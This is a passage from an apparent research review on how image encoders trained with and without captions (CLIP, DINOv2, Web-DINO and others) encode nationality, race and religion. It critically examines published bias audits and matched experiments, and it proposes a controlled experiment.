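The Arab-Muslim test came out the same way in every encoder that either team tested. Patch size made no difference here (1.20 and 1.22 for the two versions of DINO). Brinkmann and colleagues take this consistency as a sign that the association comes from the training pictures, and they may well be right. But all the encoders were tested on the same ten pictures of each group, so they could also agree because one set happens to be darker or more cluttered than the other. Repeating the test with new pictures, matched for brightness and background, would be a simple way to find out.

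If the result holds up, an image encoder can learn an unfavourable association with Arab-Muslims without captions. CLIP's association is much more specific than "unpleasant". Goh and colleagues found that it places the written word "Muslims" close to "terrorist".

Brinkmann and colleagues also tried changing the training pictures, though only for gender. They used an image generator to replace men with women, and women with men, in ImageNet pictures, producing 159,393 new ones. When they trained MoCo from scratch with these pictures added, its association of men with careers and women with family fell from 1.25 to 1.04. MAE's rose slightly, from 0.50 to 0.55. Training pictures therefore affect associations, but a developer can't assume that the same change will work on every encoder. Nobody seems to have tried this for ethnicity or religion, where it is much less clear what an edited picture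 should look like.

### How DINOv2 labels people

Meta tested whether associations inside DINOv2 affect the output of a system built on it. It trained a linear classifier on the model's frozen embeddings, with 619 ImageNet categories sorted into four groups: human, possibly human (scarves, glasses, beards), non-human, and crime. It then classified 2,955 pictures of people who had stated their own age and gender. A picture counted towards a group if one of its five most likely labels belonged to that group and had a probability of at least 0.1.

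No one received a non-human label, so if DINOv2 has anything like CLIP's gorilla neuron, it didn't affect these labels. Crime labels appeared for 0.2% of darker-skinned men and for no one else. Meta traced them to two pictures with prison-like bars in the background.

The clearest difference was between men and women. The classifier gave a human label to 97.3% of darker-skinned women and 97.7% of lighter-skinned women, but to only 86.1% of darker-skinned men and 84.0% of lighter-skinned men, many of whom it labelled "beard". The small differences by skin tone are somewhat reassuring, but the test doesn't cover nationality, ethnicity or religion, and it catches only gross errors. An encoder could pass it and still place one group slightly closer to weapons than another.

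### Objects in richer and poorer homes

Dollar Street is a collection of photographs of household objects, taken in homes with known incomes around the world. The version that Meta used has 16,073 pictures from 289 households in 54 countries, and the task is to recognise 94 kinds of object and scene. Meta reported these scores (in per cent) for SEER and its two DINO models:

| Homes | SEER | DINOv2 | DINOv3 |
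|---|---|---|---|
| Low income | 59.7 | 67.4 | 69.6 |
| Medium income | 78.5 | 83.3 | 85.7 |
| High income | 86.6 | 90.5 | 90.9 |
| Africa | 65.9 | 74.0 | 76.7 |
| Asia | 76.3 | 81.6 | 83.0 |
| Americas | 81.1 | 86.2 | 88.0 |
| Europe | 85.6 | 89.7 | 90.7 |

DINOv3's gap between high-income and low-income homes is only slightly smaller than DINOv2's when both are calculated in the same way. DINOv3 scores 23.4% lower on low-income homes than on high-income homes, and DINOv2 scores 25.5% lower. Meta reports a larger improvement, from 31.7% to 23%, but the 31.7% figure doesn't follow from the published scores. Between Europe and Africa, where Meta puts DINOv3's gap at over 14%, the relative difference shrank from 17.5% for DINOv2 to 15.4% for DINOv3.

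The change is even smaller when measured by failures instead of successes. DINOv2 failed 3.4 times as often in low-income homes as in high-income ones, and DINOv3 failed 3.3 times as often. SEER had the lowest ratio of the three, 3.0, but only because it failed more often in high-income homes than the other two did.

These gaps matter to anyone who uses the encoders, but they measure unequal recognition rather than whether an encoder has a concept of culture. The task is to recognise a stove, whether it is a gas hob or three stones around a fire. An encoder could get a perfect score with no information about where the kitchen is. Ignoring the location would help, because stoves in Malawi and Sweden should get the same label. An encoder that separates Malawian kitchens from Swedish ones very cleanly could still fail to recognise the stove in one of them.

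The cause of the gaps is also unclear. Income varies by region, so some of the difference between Europe and Africa may be a difference between rich and poor homes. An image-only encoder needs a classifier trained on labelled pictures to name a stove, and if those pictures mostly show stoves from rich countries, the classifier will add its own gap.

An image encoder may do well on a region despite having few training pictures from it. SEER was trained on pictures from outside the European Union, but it still performed best on Europe. This is only weak evidence, because some European countries are outside the EU, and North American homes may look similar enough to European ones to make up for the missing EU pictures.

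Dollar Street could be used to test for cultural information directly. A researcher could take pictures of one kind of object, such as stoves, from homes with similar incomes, and train a linear probe on their embeddings to identify the region. If the probe worked on households left out of training, the embeddings would contain information about regional differences in kitchens that income doesn't explain. Running the test on both CLIP and DINOv2 would compare the two encoders on scenes of everyday life, where the probe couldn't rely on flags or monuments.

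## Experiments that keep the images and remove the captions

Running the Dollar Street test on CLIP and DINOv2 would still compare encoders trained on different pictures. Since 2021, several teams have trained both kinds of encoder on the same pictures, but their results mostly concern objects, printed text and question answering. One later study measured geography on nearly matched encoders, but no published study up to late 2026 appears to have tested ethnicity or religion this way.

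### Early comparisons

*SLIP* (Mu, Kirillov and colleagues, 2021) compares three encoders trained on the same 15 million Flickr pictures: CLIP, which uses captions; SimCLR, which does not; and SLIP, which adds the two losses together. With a base-size vision transformer, linear probes on ImageNet scored 66.5% for CLIP, 64.0% for SimCLR and 72.1% for SLIP. Because SLIP is SimCLR plus a caption loss, the 8.1-point difference between them is a fairly direct measure of what captions add.

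On the Country211 probe, CLIP scored 24.9% and SLIP 25.1%, so adding image-only training to captions hardly improved country recognition, although it raised the average over 26 tests from 68.0% to 71.5%. The table has no result for SimCLR, which would have shown how much captions help an encoder recognise countries when the training images are the same.

*Is a Caption Worth a Thousand Images?* (Santurkar, Dubois and colleagues, 2022) matched CLIP and SimCLR more closely and found that the benefit of captions depends heavily on what they are like. Trained on about 120,000 pictures with captions written by paid annotators, CLIP averaged 57.5% on object recognition tasks and SimCLR 56.0%. Trained on 100,000 Flickr pictures with their owners' titles, CLIP averaged 34.7% and SimCLR 55.5%. But with 500,000 Flickr pictures, CLIP averaged 58.8% and SimCLR 55.4%.

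The annotators' captions describe what is in the picture, while Flickr users often add what it doesn't show. Although the Flickr captions are less descriptive, they may well be more useful for learning about countries, because a title is more likely to say where someone took the photo. The annotators were told not to use proper names. Another dataset in the study, Conceptual Captions, replaces names with general terms, so one caption describes cricketers after a "victory over country". An encoder trained on such captions could learn a lot about cricket but very little about countries such as Pakistan.

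### Ten million pictures

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Data or Language Supervision*, trained CLIP and DINO on the same 10 million pictures from DataComp, a public collection of captioned web pictures. Both encoders used the same network (ViT-B/16), optimiser and learning rate, and both went through the pictures 20 times. Linear probes gave these accuracies:

| Test | CLIP (with captions) | DINO (without) |
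|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 65.8% | 66.4% |
| CIFAR-10, ten kinds of animal and vehicle | 90.7% | 92.1% |
| Car models | 74.7% | 54.1% |
| Bird species | 52.3% | 43.0% |
| Flower species | 78.7% | 80.7% |

The encoders trained with and without captions do about equally well on ImageNet, so captions didn't help with everything. Liu and colleagues conclude that captions help an encoder distinguish categories that look alike. The results for cars and birds support this, but those for flowers do not. This may be because web captions name the model of a car more often than the species of a flower. If so, captions help mainly with the distinctions they name, and they should help with nationality to the extent that they mention countries.

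The two encoders aren't perfectly matched. DINO processes several crops of each picture, so an equal number of passes doesn't mean equal computation, and a single learning rate may suit one method better than the other. Liu and colleagues don't report repeating the training with other random seeds, so a 2-point difference on flowers could be due to chance, though a 20-point difference on cars is very unlikely to be.

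To see how the embeddings differ, the team calculated the cosine similarity of pairs of pictures in CLIP and in DINO. They collected the pairs that scored above 0.8 in CLIP but below 0.5 in DINO, and the pairs with the opposite pattern. In their examples, the pairs that are close only in CLIP show the same kind of object or the same printed text, while the pairs that are close only in DINO have similar colours or styles.

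This agrees with what the two loss functions reward. But a similarity of 0.8 may be common in one encoder and rare in the other, so the fixed cut-offs may be stricter for one than for the other. Ranking the pairs within each encoder would be fairer. The same method would suit pairs such as the Brandenburg Gate and German football fans, but the team didn't look for pairs from the same country.

Liu and colleagues also measured the average similarity between images in two small tests. For pictures that each contained a different letter or digit, it was 0.713 in CLIP and 0.877 in DINO, so CLIP separated the symbols better. For simple patterns such as grids and dots, it was 0.497 in CLIP and 0.478 in DINO. They take the second result as support for DINO being more sensitive to visual structure, but a difference of 0.019 is weak evidence.

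Finally, they built each encoder into LLaVA-1.5, a multimodal model, and tested it on 20 sets of questions. With the language model Vicuna-7B, CLIP scored 47.5% on reading text in pictures and DINO scored 40.0%, while their scores in the other categories differed by less than half a point. With Qwen2-7B instead, CLIP's lead in reading text shrank from 7.5 points to 3.8, but it now also led by 3.9 points on general questions. The apparent effect of captions therefore depends partly on the language model.

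### Two billion pictures

Fan, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Language-Free Visual Representation Learning*, ran a much larger comparison. They used two billion pictures from MetaCLIP, a public reproduction of CLIP's dataset, to train CLIP models and image-only models with DINOv2's method. They called the image-only models Web-DINO. They then connected each frozen encoder to the same language model, Llama-3 8B, and averaged the scores on 16 question-answering benchmarks. Four of these test the reading of text, charts and documents:

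| Parameters in encoder | Web-DINO, all 16 | CLIP, all 16 | Web-DINO, text and charts | CLIP, text and charts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 49.0 | 52.3 | 23.3 | 36.5 |
| 2 billion | 50.8 | 53.0 | 26.8 | 36.1 |
| 3 billion | 51.7 | 53.2 | 28.3 | 36.8 |
| 5 billion | 52.8 | 52.5 | 30.2 | 34.9 |
| 7 billion | 53.9 | 53.0 | 31.4 | 35.3 |

The image-only Web-DINO models improve with every increase in size and overtake CLIP at 5 billion parameters. Their 0.3-point lead could easily be noise, since CLIP's average moves up and down by as much as 0.7 points from one size to the next. The steady improvement is much better evidence that image-only training benefits from scale.

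Even at 7 billion parameters, Web-DINO was almost 4 points behind CLIP on text and charts. It made up for this on the benchmarks that depend most on visual detail, averaging 61.5 to CLIP's 55.4. Training Web-DINO longer, to process eight billion pictures instead of two billion, raised its score on text and charts to 39.4.

Fan and colleagues suspected that the image-only models learned to read from writing in the pictures. To test this, they had a small multimodal model, SmolVLM2, answer whether each picture contained readable text. It said yes for 50.3% of them. A stricter question, about charts, tables and documents, kept only 1.3%. They then trained 2-billion-parameter Web-DINO models on each selection:

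| Training pictures | Text and charts | All 16 |
|---|---|---|
| All pictures | 26.8 | 50.8 |
| Pictures with readable text | 33.2 | 53.4 |
| Charts, tables and documents | 40.4 | 53.7 |
| All pictures, with captions (CLIP) | 36.1 | 53.0 |

The model trained on charts and documents without captions beat CLIP at reading them. Each model processed two billion pictures in total, so this one went through its roughly 26 million pictures about 77 times. The gain in the overall average from training on pictures with readable text is less certain, because more than a third of it comes from one mathematics benchmark, where the score rose from 15.9 to 31.4, well above that of any other Web-DINO model. Fan and colleagues also didn't train CLIP on the selected pictures, so the experiment shows that the choice of pictures can make up for missing captions, but captions might still have improved the results.

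### Agreement with language models

Fan and colleagues also investigated why image-only encoders work so well with language models. They took captioned pictures from Wikipedia, gave the pictures to an encoder and the captions to a Llama model that had never been connected to it, and measured how closely the two matched in which items they treated as similar. Web-DINO matched Llama more closely than DINOv2 did. Making the encoder larger increased the match a little, and training it on more pictures increased it most.

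Maniparambil, Akshulakov and colleagues had earlier found considerable agreement between image and text encoders, even for DINOv2, in *Do Vision and Language Encoders Represent the World Similarly?* (2024). They tried to match 500 pictures with their shuffled captions using a text encoder trained without images. Apart from 320 correct pairs that served as a guide, they used only the similarities among the pictures and among the captions. They matched 66.0% correctly with DINOv2 and 72.3% with CLIP's image encoder.

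This is possible because things that look alike often have similar descriptions. Two pictures of dogs look alike, and the sentences "a dog on a lawn" and "a dog in a park" are also similar. Nationality is much harder because the gate and the football fans share a country but don't look alike. The captions in that matching test came from the annotators who were told to avoid proper names, so the result is almost no evidence about countries. Wikipedia's captions must include many place names, but Fan and colleagues report only an overall score. A useful variant would measure agreement only on pairs that share a country but have different subjects.

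### How the two results fit together

The two studies' results conflict less than their conclusions do. In both, captions help most with reading text. Liu and colleagues trained encoders with about 86 million parameters on 200 million picture views (10 million pictures, 20 times each). Fan and colleagues' smallest models were more than ten times as large and processed ten times as many picture views. Captions may simply let smaller encoders learn some things sooner. But Fan and colleagues didn't publish probe results for cars or birds, so nobody knows whether the largest differences Liu and colleagues found would also shrink with scale.

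Testing through a language model makes the comparison harder to interpret. Liu and colleagues' results changed substantially when they switched from Vicuna to Qwen2, although Fan and colleagues expected their own results to be similar with other language models. Fan and colleagues also trained the language model on a large set of questions and answers about pictures. It could therefore learn to combine scattered clues, as a probe does, so equal scores don't mean that two encoders hold the same concepts.

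### Language in image-only data

Image-only training on these pictures still includes some language, because writing in a picture can act as a partial caption. If a street scene includes a sign reading "München", DINO may take one crop with the sign and another with only house fronts, and its loss trains the network to give both matching outputs. With enough pictures of Bavarian streets, the network could learn to connect the written name with the local architecture. This is a plausible way for DINO to learn about places from words, but neither team tested it. In the larger DINOv3 models, written names of countries and their capitals lie close together.

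Captions also determined which pictures were available. MetaCLIP follows CLIP's method of collecting pictures, which uses a list of search terms and limits the number of pictures per term. A picture of a Peruvian market is more likely to be included if its caption contains a listed term such as "Peru", and the limit stops very common terms from crowding out rare ones. Web-DINO never receives the captions, but they influence how many pictures of Peruvian markets it is trained on. Mu and colleagues' Flickr pictures came from a subset chosen for having English titles or descriptions, which presumably favours some countries over others.

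The choice of pictures can have a large effect on image-only training. When Mu and colleagues trained SimCLR on the Flickr pictures instead of ImageNet, its accuracy on ImageNet fell from 74.5% to 64.0%, though part of that drop is expected because the test also used ImageNet. A matched experiment measures only what captions add once the pictures have been chosen. If the pictures were chosen using their captions, some of the effect of language is present in both encoders, and the comparison misses it.

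### The closest test of geography

*Textual Supervision Enhances Geospatial Representations in Vision-Language Models* (Locatelli, Tonucci and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing countries on matched encoders. It fits linear probes to predict latitude and longitude from up to 5,000 landmark photographs, and includes published models trained on MetaCLIP data with and without captions. The score, R², is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a probe that does no better than always guessing the average location.

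| Encoder | Parameters | Pictures processed in training | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetaCLIP (captions) | 87 million | 12.8 billion | 0.53 |
| MetaCLIP (captions) | 300 million | 12.8 billion | 0.70 |
| MetaCLIP (captions) | 600 million | 12.8 billion | 0.73 |
| Web-DINO | 300 million | 2 billion | 0.26 |
| Web-DINO | 1 billion | 2 billion | 0.39 |
| Web-DINO | 7 billion | 8 billion | 0.56 |

At 300 million parameters, MetaCLIP scored far higher than Web-DINO, but it had also processed more than six times as many pictures. The largest Web-DINO is a better comparison because it had processed almost two-thirds as many pictures as MetaCLIP. It still scored well below the 300-million-parameter MetaCLIP, despite being 23 times its size, so captions probably do make location easier to extract. At 7 billion parameters, Web-DINO was already ahead of CLIP on question answering, so a lead there doesn't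 guarantee a lead on geography.

Astruc and colleagues found a much smaller difference between DINOv2 and CLIP on street photographs, but they trained their classifiers on 4.9 million labelled pictures. A probe trained on a few thousand can succeed only if location is prominent in the embeddings. Captions may therefore concentrate information about location that image-only encoders also contain in a more scattered form. Locatelli and colleagues also tried nonlinear probes, which did little better, but they trained them on the same small sets.

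Reading text in the images could account for part of the difference. When the team grouped Flickr pictures by content, models trained with language encoded some information about where pictures of signs and text were taken, but image-only models did not. The score also measures distance rather than nationality, so a probe could do quite well by telling Europe from South America while confusing Germany with Poland. Landmarks are also a favourable case for captions, which often name them.

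### The missing experiment

An experiment on nationality, ethnicity and religion would need more than one encoder with captions and one without. Removing captions takes away every word at once, including the ones that teach an encoder about dogs and cars. To find out whether words such as "Brazilian" or "Buddhist" matter, researchers would also have to train encoders on captions that lack only those words. There is a precedent in Conceptual Captions, which replaced names of all kinds. (A later, larger version replaced only the names of people.) Six conditions would cover the main questions:

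| Training condition | What it helps to test |
|---|---|
| Pictures only | What an encoder learns without captions |
| Full captions | The total effect of captions |
| Captions without words for countries, ethnic groups or religions | The effect of those words |
| Captions with equally many other names removed | Whether shorter captions alone explain a change |
| Pictures only, with printed words blurred | The effect of writing in the pictures |
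| Full captions, with printed words blurred | Whether captions matter more when there is nothing to read |

All six should use the same pictures, drawn at random from a captioned collection without regard to their text. SimCLR would be the best image-only method for the main comparison, because its loss has nearly the same form as CLIP's. DINO could then serve as a check. All six must also apply the same random changes to the pictures during training. When Santurkar and colleagues used only CLIP's usual resizing and cropping, CLIP's average accuracy fell by 10% and SimCLR's by 50%, so a comparison limited to those changes could greatly exaggerate the benefit of captions.

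Ten million images would be enough to start with. In a random sample of that size from LAION-400M, about 44,000 captions would contain the word "China", based on Girrbach and colleagues' count. Far fewer would mention small countries, so the first experiment should keep to countries and religions that captions mention often. Researchers should also train at two or more sizes, since Fan and colleagues found that the effect of captions can change with scale.

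**Features.** Counting country features would require the same precautions as counting them in CLIP and DINOv2, including using several autoencoders per encoder and images of the same subjects from every country. A religion feature should respond to more than one kind of evidence, such as buildings and ceremonies, so that a detector of domes doesn't count as a concept of Islam. *Interpretable Debiasing of Vision-Language Models for Social Fairness* (2026) provides a partial example. It reports the proportion of features tied to each of seven racial categories in the image encoders of multimodal models. The proportions followed a similar trend across autoencoder sizes.

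The first probe could use Country211, but the researchers should repeat it on pictures that have no readable text and show the same subjects from every country. They should also vary the number of labelled examples. If the captioned encoder does better with 10 examples per country but not with 1,000, captions have made the information more prominent but added little. For culture, Goyal and colleagues suggest testing weddings, which look different around the world. Probes for religion should use places and ceremonies, not portraits.

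**Associations.** The attributes have to be pictures rather than words so that researchers can run the same test on every encoder. *Biases Propagate in Encoder-based Vision-Language Models* (2025) uses faces from the Chicago Face Database and pictures from OASIS, a collection chosen to represent pleasant and unpleasant content. The faces could help test associations with race, but nationality and religion would need new pictures. Researchers should match the sets of pictures for brightness and also run the test on an untrained network.

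Repeating the training matters most, because a single captioned encoder would beat a single image-only encoder half the time even if captions had no effect. All the captioned encoders would beat all the image-only ones by chance in 1 of 20 experiments with three of each, and in 1 of 252 with five of each. Liu and colleagues trained on four A100 graphics processors for three days. If every encoder took that long, training five in each of the six conditions would take 360 processor-days, which a well-funded university laboratory could afford.

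If only the encoders trained on full captions developed country features, but image-only encoders did equally well on probes, captions would mainly organise information that the pictures already supply. If removing country names eliminated those features but removing other names did not, the country names would be the cause. An unfavourable association that appeared equally in all six conditions would more likely come from the pictures, so editing the captions would probably not remove it.

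## Audits of nationality, race and religion in CLIP

Until someone runs that experiment, most of the evidence on how encoders trained on captions treat people comes from audits of released models. A typical audit gives CLIP a set of faces and a list of words, and measures which words lie closest to which faces. The audits have found large differences between groups, especially for Muslims and people from the Middle East. They provide much less evidence about whether captions caused those differences.

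### OpenAI's own audit

*Evaluating CLIP* (Agarwal, Krueger and colleagues, 2021) describes an audit that OpenAI ran on its own model. The researchers gave a large version of CLIP (ViT-L/14) 10,000 pictures from FairFace, a collection of faces from Flickr with similar numbers in each of seven racial groups. CLIP matched each face to the closest of 21 labels. Fourteen labels named a race and a gender, four were non-human ("animal", "gorilla", "chimpanzee" and "orangutan"), and three concerned crime ("thief", "criminal" and "suspicious person").

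| Race in FairFace | Non-human label | Crime label |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 14.4% | 16.4% |
| Indian | 7.6% | 24.4% |
| White | 5.5% | 24.9% |
| Latino | 3.7% | 10.8% |
| Middle Eastern | 2.0% | 19.7% |
| Southeast Asian | 1.9% | 4.4% |
| East Asian | 0.0% | 1.3% |

Overall, CLIP gave 4.9% of the faces a non-human label. The rate for Black faces was almost twice the next highest, too large a difference to be chance. This difference fits with the neuron that responds to both dark-skinned people and gorillas, but Goh and colleagues found that neuron in a different version of CLIP, and the audit doesn't trace the labels to any part of the network.

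White faces have the highest rate in the crime column, but this doesn't mean that CLIP associates White people with crime more than anyone else. CLIP chooses a crime label whenever it is closer to the face than the other labels are, and the other labels fit White faces poorly. When CLIP had to name the race of FairFace faces, it got 58.3% of the White faces right, against 91.3% of the others. Wolfe, Banaji and Caliskan later investigated this weakness in *Evidence for Hypodescent in Visual Semantic AI* (2022). The low rates for East Asian faces may likewise mean only that the label "East Asian" fits them so well that CLIP rarely chooses another.

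Agarwal and colleagues showed how much CLIP's classifications depend on the list of labels. CLIP gave non-human and crime labels most often to people under 20, so the team added the label "child". The combined share of non-human and crime labels fell from 35.0% to 4.3% for children aged 3 to 9, and from 29.5% to 14.7% for those aged 10 to 19. It hardly changed for people in their twenties (16.3% to 15.0%).

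Adding the label "child" didn't change CLIP itself. Each child's face was as close to "thief" as before, but "child" was closer. The percentages measure how often a label is the closest match on a particular list, not how strongly CLIP associates a group with crime or animals. A developer can lower them by adding better labels, but that wouldn't change the results when someone searches a photo library for "thief", because the search uses only that word. The team broke down the new label's effect by age but not by race, so it's unclear whether the label narrowed the gap between Black faces and the rest.

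### Who counts as American

Wolfe and Caliskan (2022), in *American == White in Multimodal Language-and-Image AI*, tested nationality more directly. They used 597 portraits from the Chicago Face Database of volunteers facing the camera with a neutral expression against a white background. The volunteers, all recruited in the United States, stated their own race or ethnicity (Asian, Black, Latino or White).

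The study covered three models: CLIP, SLIP (which adds image-only training to CLIP's) and BLIP, an image-text model that can also write captions and answer questions. Wolfe and Caliskan measured whether White faces lay closer than other faces to "we" words (such as "our" and "familiar") rather than "they" words (such as "other" and "there"). They also tested single phrases, including "a photo of someone who is patriotic" and "a photo of someone who is an immigrant to America". A positive effect size means that the text is closer to White faces:

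| Text | White faces compared with | CLIP | SLIP | BLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "We" words | Asian | 0.46 | 0.64 | 0.51 |
| "We" words | Black | −0.01 | 0.49 | 0.34 |
| "We" words | Latino | 0.45 | −0.49 | 0.65 |
| Patriotic | Asian | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.56 |
| Patriotic | Black | 0.52 | 1.23 | 0.32 |
| Patriotic | Latino | 0.62 | 0.15 | 0.29 |
| Immigrant | Asian | −1.19 | −1.06 | −1.03 |
| Immigrant | Black | −0.22 | 0.12 | −1.50 |
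| Immigrant | Latino | −1.41 | −1.71 | −1.38 |

The result is clearest for the immigrant phrase, which all three models placed much closer to Asian and Latino faces than to White ones. The "we" words are a more doubtful test of nationality, since "familiar" and "here" have no particular connection with America. Wolfe and Caliskan took this test from psychology, where it measures whom people see as part of their own group.

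These scores can be hard to interpret. For example, the phrase "A photo of someone who treats people of all races and backgrounds equally" was much further from White faces than from Black ones in CLIP (−1.96). Wolfe and Caliskan link this to a finding that people see White Americans as less egalitarian. But the phrase contains the word "races", which may appear more often in captions of people who aren't White.

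SLIP reversed that result (1.05) and also placed the "we" words closer to Latino faces than to White ones. Its image-only training may not explain these differences, because SLIP was also trained on different and far fewer pictures than this version of CLIP. Auditing the CLIP model that Mu and colleagues trained on SLIP's pictures would be a much fairer comparison. Adding image-only training did not remove the association between Latino faces and immigration, which was strongest in SLIP.

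The largest differences came from BLIP's answers to questions. BLIP answered "yes" to "Is this person an American?" for 96.7% of White people, 68.5% of Black people, 61.1% of Latino people and 2.8% of Asian people. It can answer "I don't know", but it never did here. When asked which state each person lived in, it named a US state for every White person but answered "China" for 53.2% of the Asian people. It placed 63.9% of the Latino people in California and 26.9% in New York, so it put many of them in the United States without calling them American.

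These answers would be harmful in a real product, but they are weaker evidence about image encoders. BLIP's language component generated them, and it could have learned from text alone to connect words for Asian people with China.

CLIP's associations with individual states were more accurate. Wolfe and Caliskan ranked faces by their closeness to "a photo of someone who lives in" each state, and the rankings explained 74% of the variation in the states' racial make-up. Asian and Black faces came up more often than census figures predict, which the researchers take as a sign of bias. However, they had balanced the faces so that each group made up a quarter, and most states have a smaller share of Asian and of Black residents than that. A random ranking would therefore also have over-represented both groups.

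### White as the default

Linguists call a word "marked" when it has an extra element that its counterpart lacks, as "lioness" does compared with "lion". *Markedness in Visual Semantic AI* (Wolfe and Caliskan, 2022) tested whether CLIP treats race in a similar way. For each of 86,744 FairFace pictures, CLIP chose between "a photo of a person" and seven labels that added a race. It chose the plain label for 47.9% of White faces, under 17% of Middle Eastern faces, and at most 5.0% of the faces in each of the other five groups.

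Captions could easily produce this. If people write "a Black woman" or "an Indian man" more often than "a White woman", CLIP is trained often to match faces with the first two phrases but rarely with the third. OpenAI hasn't published CLIP's training set, so outsiders can't count how often each phrase appears.

BLIP's captions for the Chicago portraits followed the same pattern. They never mentioned race for White people, but did for 12.8% to 36.7% of Asian people and 2.0% to 18.3% of Black people, depending on a setting that controls how varied the captions are.

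In the FairFace study, Wolfe and Caliskan also compared the faces in each group with one another, without using any text. The average cosine similarity between the embeddings of two faces was 0.573 for White people, 0.604 for Black people and 0.626 for Indian people. Wolfe and Caliskan interpret a higher value as a sign that race has more influence on CLIP's embeddings of that group. It could also mean that the White people in FairFace look more varied, for instance in hair colour, or appear in more varied settings. If the same calculation with DINOv2, which is trained without captions, put the groups in the same order, captions would be an unlikely explanation for the differences.

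### Faces between two groups

Hypodescent is the practice of assigning people of mixed ancestry to the group with lower status. In the United States, its strictest form was the "one-drop rule", which counted anyone with a Black ancestor as Black. To test CLIP for it, Wolfe and colleagues used an image generator to turn Asian, Black and Latino faces from the Chicago database gradually into White faces of the same gender. They made 1,000 sequences of 21 pictures for each combination of group and gender. CLIP then had to choose between the label for the original group and "a photo of a White person". These are the results for the middle picture of each sequence:

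| Faces blended | Women given the non-White label | Men given the non-White label |
|---|---|---|
| Asian and White | 89.1% | 47.2% |
| Black and White | 69.7% | 53.8% |
| Latino and White | 75.8% | 45.2% |

Hypodescent in CLIP is strong for women, but for men it is small for one pair of groups and absent for the other two. In psychology experiments, people apply hypodescent more strongly to men, so CLIP's choices do not simply copy human ones.

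A further result suggests a simpler explanation. As the faces changed from Black to White, their similarity to the label "Black" fell steadily, but their similarity to "White" hardly changed. In effect, CLIP labeled a face "Black" when its similarity to that label exceeded a nearly fixed value.

Suppose that similarity to "Black" falls evenly from 0.30 to 0.26 over the sequence while similarity to "White" stays at 0.275 (invented but realistic numbers). The label then switches when the face is 62.5% White, which looks like hypodescent. If similarity to "White" were 0.285 instead, the label would switch at 37.5%, which would look like the reverse. Rewording the White label could plausibly change its similarity by 0.01, so the position of the switch is weak evidence of how the image encoder represents mixed ancestry.

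The forced choice between two labels also affects the result. When Wolfe and colleagues added "mixed race" to the options for Black and White men, that label was on average the closest to the intermediate faces. The middle picture is halfway between the originals in the generator's internal numbers, but it might not look halfway to a person.

The team found a more troubling association when they compared the faces with pleasant and unpleasant words. The closer a face was to the label "Black", the closer it tended to be to the unpleasant words, with a correlation of 0.48 for the blends of Black and White men and 0.41 for women. The correlation was negative for the blends of Asian and White faces (−0.43 for men and −0.22 for women) and close to zero for the Latino blends. The portraits all have the same background and pose, so differences in scenery can't explain the results, as they could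 in many association tests. Differences in brightness still could, because brightness changes along with skin tone. To check the method, the team compared CLIP's pleasantness scores for 900 varied pictures with people's ratings and found a correlation of 0.77.

### Religion and nationality together

*Multi-Modal Bias* (Janghorbani and de Melo, 2023) is the most useful audit for religion. Its dataset, MMBias, has 250 Flickr pictures for each of 14 groups, including five religions and four groups that the researchers call nationalities: American, Arab, Chinese and Mexican. "Arab" is not a nationality, and the researchers note that it covers several countries.

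They first listed the 15 words, out of 60 positive and 60 negative, that were closest to each group's pictures. The closest were "impoverished" and "terrorist" for Islam, "saint" and "saintly" for Christianity, and "undocumented" for Mexicans.

These lists are less damning than they look because some words score highly for every group. "Unjust" is on the list for all five religions and all four nationalities. The scores within each list are also close together, and for Islam "virtuous" scored slightly higher than "terrorism".

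Direct comparisons between groups are more informative because they cancel out words that score highly everywhere. Janghorbani and de Melo calculated effect sizes for CLIP in three ways: between pictures of a group and pleasant or unpleasant words, between phrases about the group and those words, and between pictures of the group and pleasant or unpleasant pictures. A positive value is unfavourable to the first group:

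| Groups | Pictures with words | Phrases with words | Pictures with pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muslim, Christian | 1.72 | 1.48 | 1.61 |
| Jewish, Christian | 1.69 | 1.24 | 1.43 |
| Muslim, Jewish | 0.47 | 0.41 | 0.75 |
| Muslim, Buddhist | 1.62 | 0.69 | 1.53 |
| Muslim, Hindu | 1.65 | 0.64 | 1.49 |
| Arab, American | 1.28 | 1.79 | 1.56 |
| Mexican, American | 1.13 | 1.75 | 1.20 |
| Chinese, American | 0.89 | 1.30 | 1.20 |

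The values in the last column are still large, even though they don't involve the text encoder. CLIP's image encoder by itself therefore places these pictures of Muslims closer to pictures of things like death and prison than it places those of Christians. The association is stronger in pictures than in phrases for the religions in the table, but weaker in pictures for the nationalities. That difference may not mean much, since there were only about 20 phrases per group.

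The content of the pictures could explain part of these results. The researchers searched Flickr with 10 to 12 keywords per group, and people then removed irrelevant pictures. If Flickr users upload more scenes of poverty or protest under the keywords for Islam than under those for Christianity, "impoverished" may accurately describe some of the pictures. Comparing the same kinds of scenes for each religion, such as weddings, prayers and family meals, would be a better test.

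Janghorbani and de Melo also tested ALBEF and ViLT, two models that process pictures and text together. Both matched pictures of Christians with positive words more readily than they did pictures of Muslims, but showed little difference between nationalities. Their scores are differences in matching probability, so they can't be compared with CLIP's effect sizes. Still, the results suggest that training on captions doesn't always lead to strong associations with nationality.

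### Faces that match "terrorist"

Because MMBias shows people in various scenes, *Identifying Implicit Social Biases in Vision-Language Models* (Hamidieh, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) used faces instead. Its word list, So-B-IT, has 374 words in areas such as crime, religion, politics and occupation. For each word, the researchers used each of four CLIP-type models to retrieve the 100 FairFace pictures closest to a short caption such as "a photo of a terrorist". The models included OpenAI's original and OpenCLIP, an open version trained on the LAION-2B collection.

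For "terrorist", CLIP retrieved mostly Middle Eastern men. The top 100 pictures are a tiny fraction of FairFace and could be unusual, so the team also calculated an association score from every face. The score is the word's average similarity to one group's faces minus its average similarity to all other faces, divided by the standard deviation of the similarities across all faces. In OpenCLIP, the score of "terrorist" for Middle Eastern people was 1.05 in the crime list and 1.11 in the politics list. If the similarities follow a bell curve, a score of 1.05 means that a random Middle Eastern face is closer to "terrorist" than a random face from the other groups almost 80% of the time.

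The other crime associations were much weaker. The closest crime word was "felon" for Black people (0.37), "psychopath" for White people (0.32) and "gang-related" for Latino people (0.20). Some non-criminal words were strongly associated with a group, such as "oriental" with East Asian people (1.14) and "jewish" with Middle Eastern people (1.08). FairFace doesn't record anyone's religion, so we can't tell whether CLIP recognises religion from faces or only associates religions with ethnic appearance.

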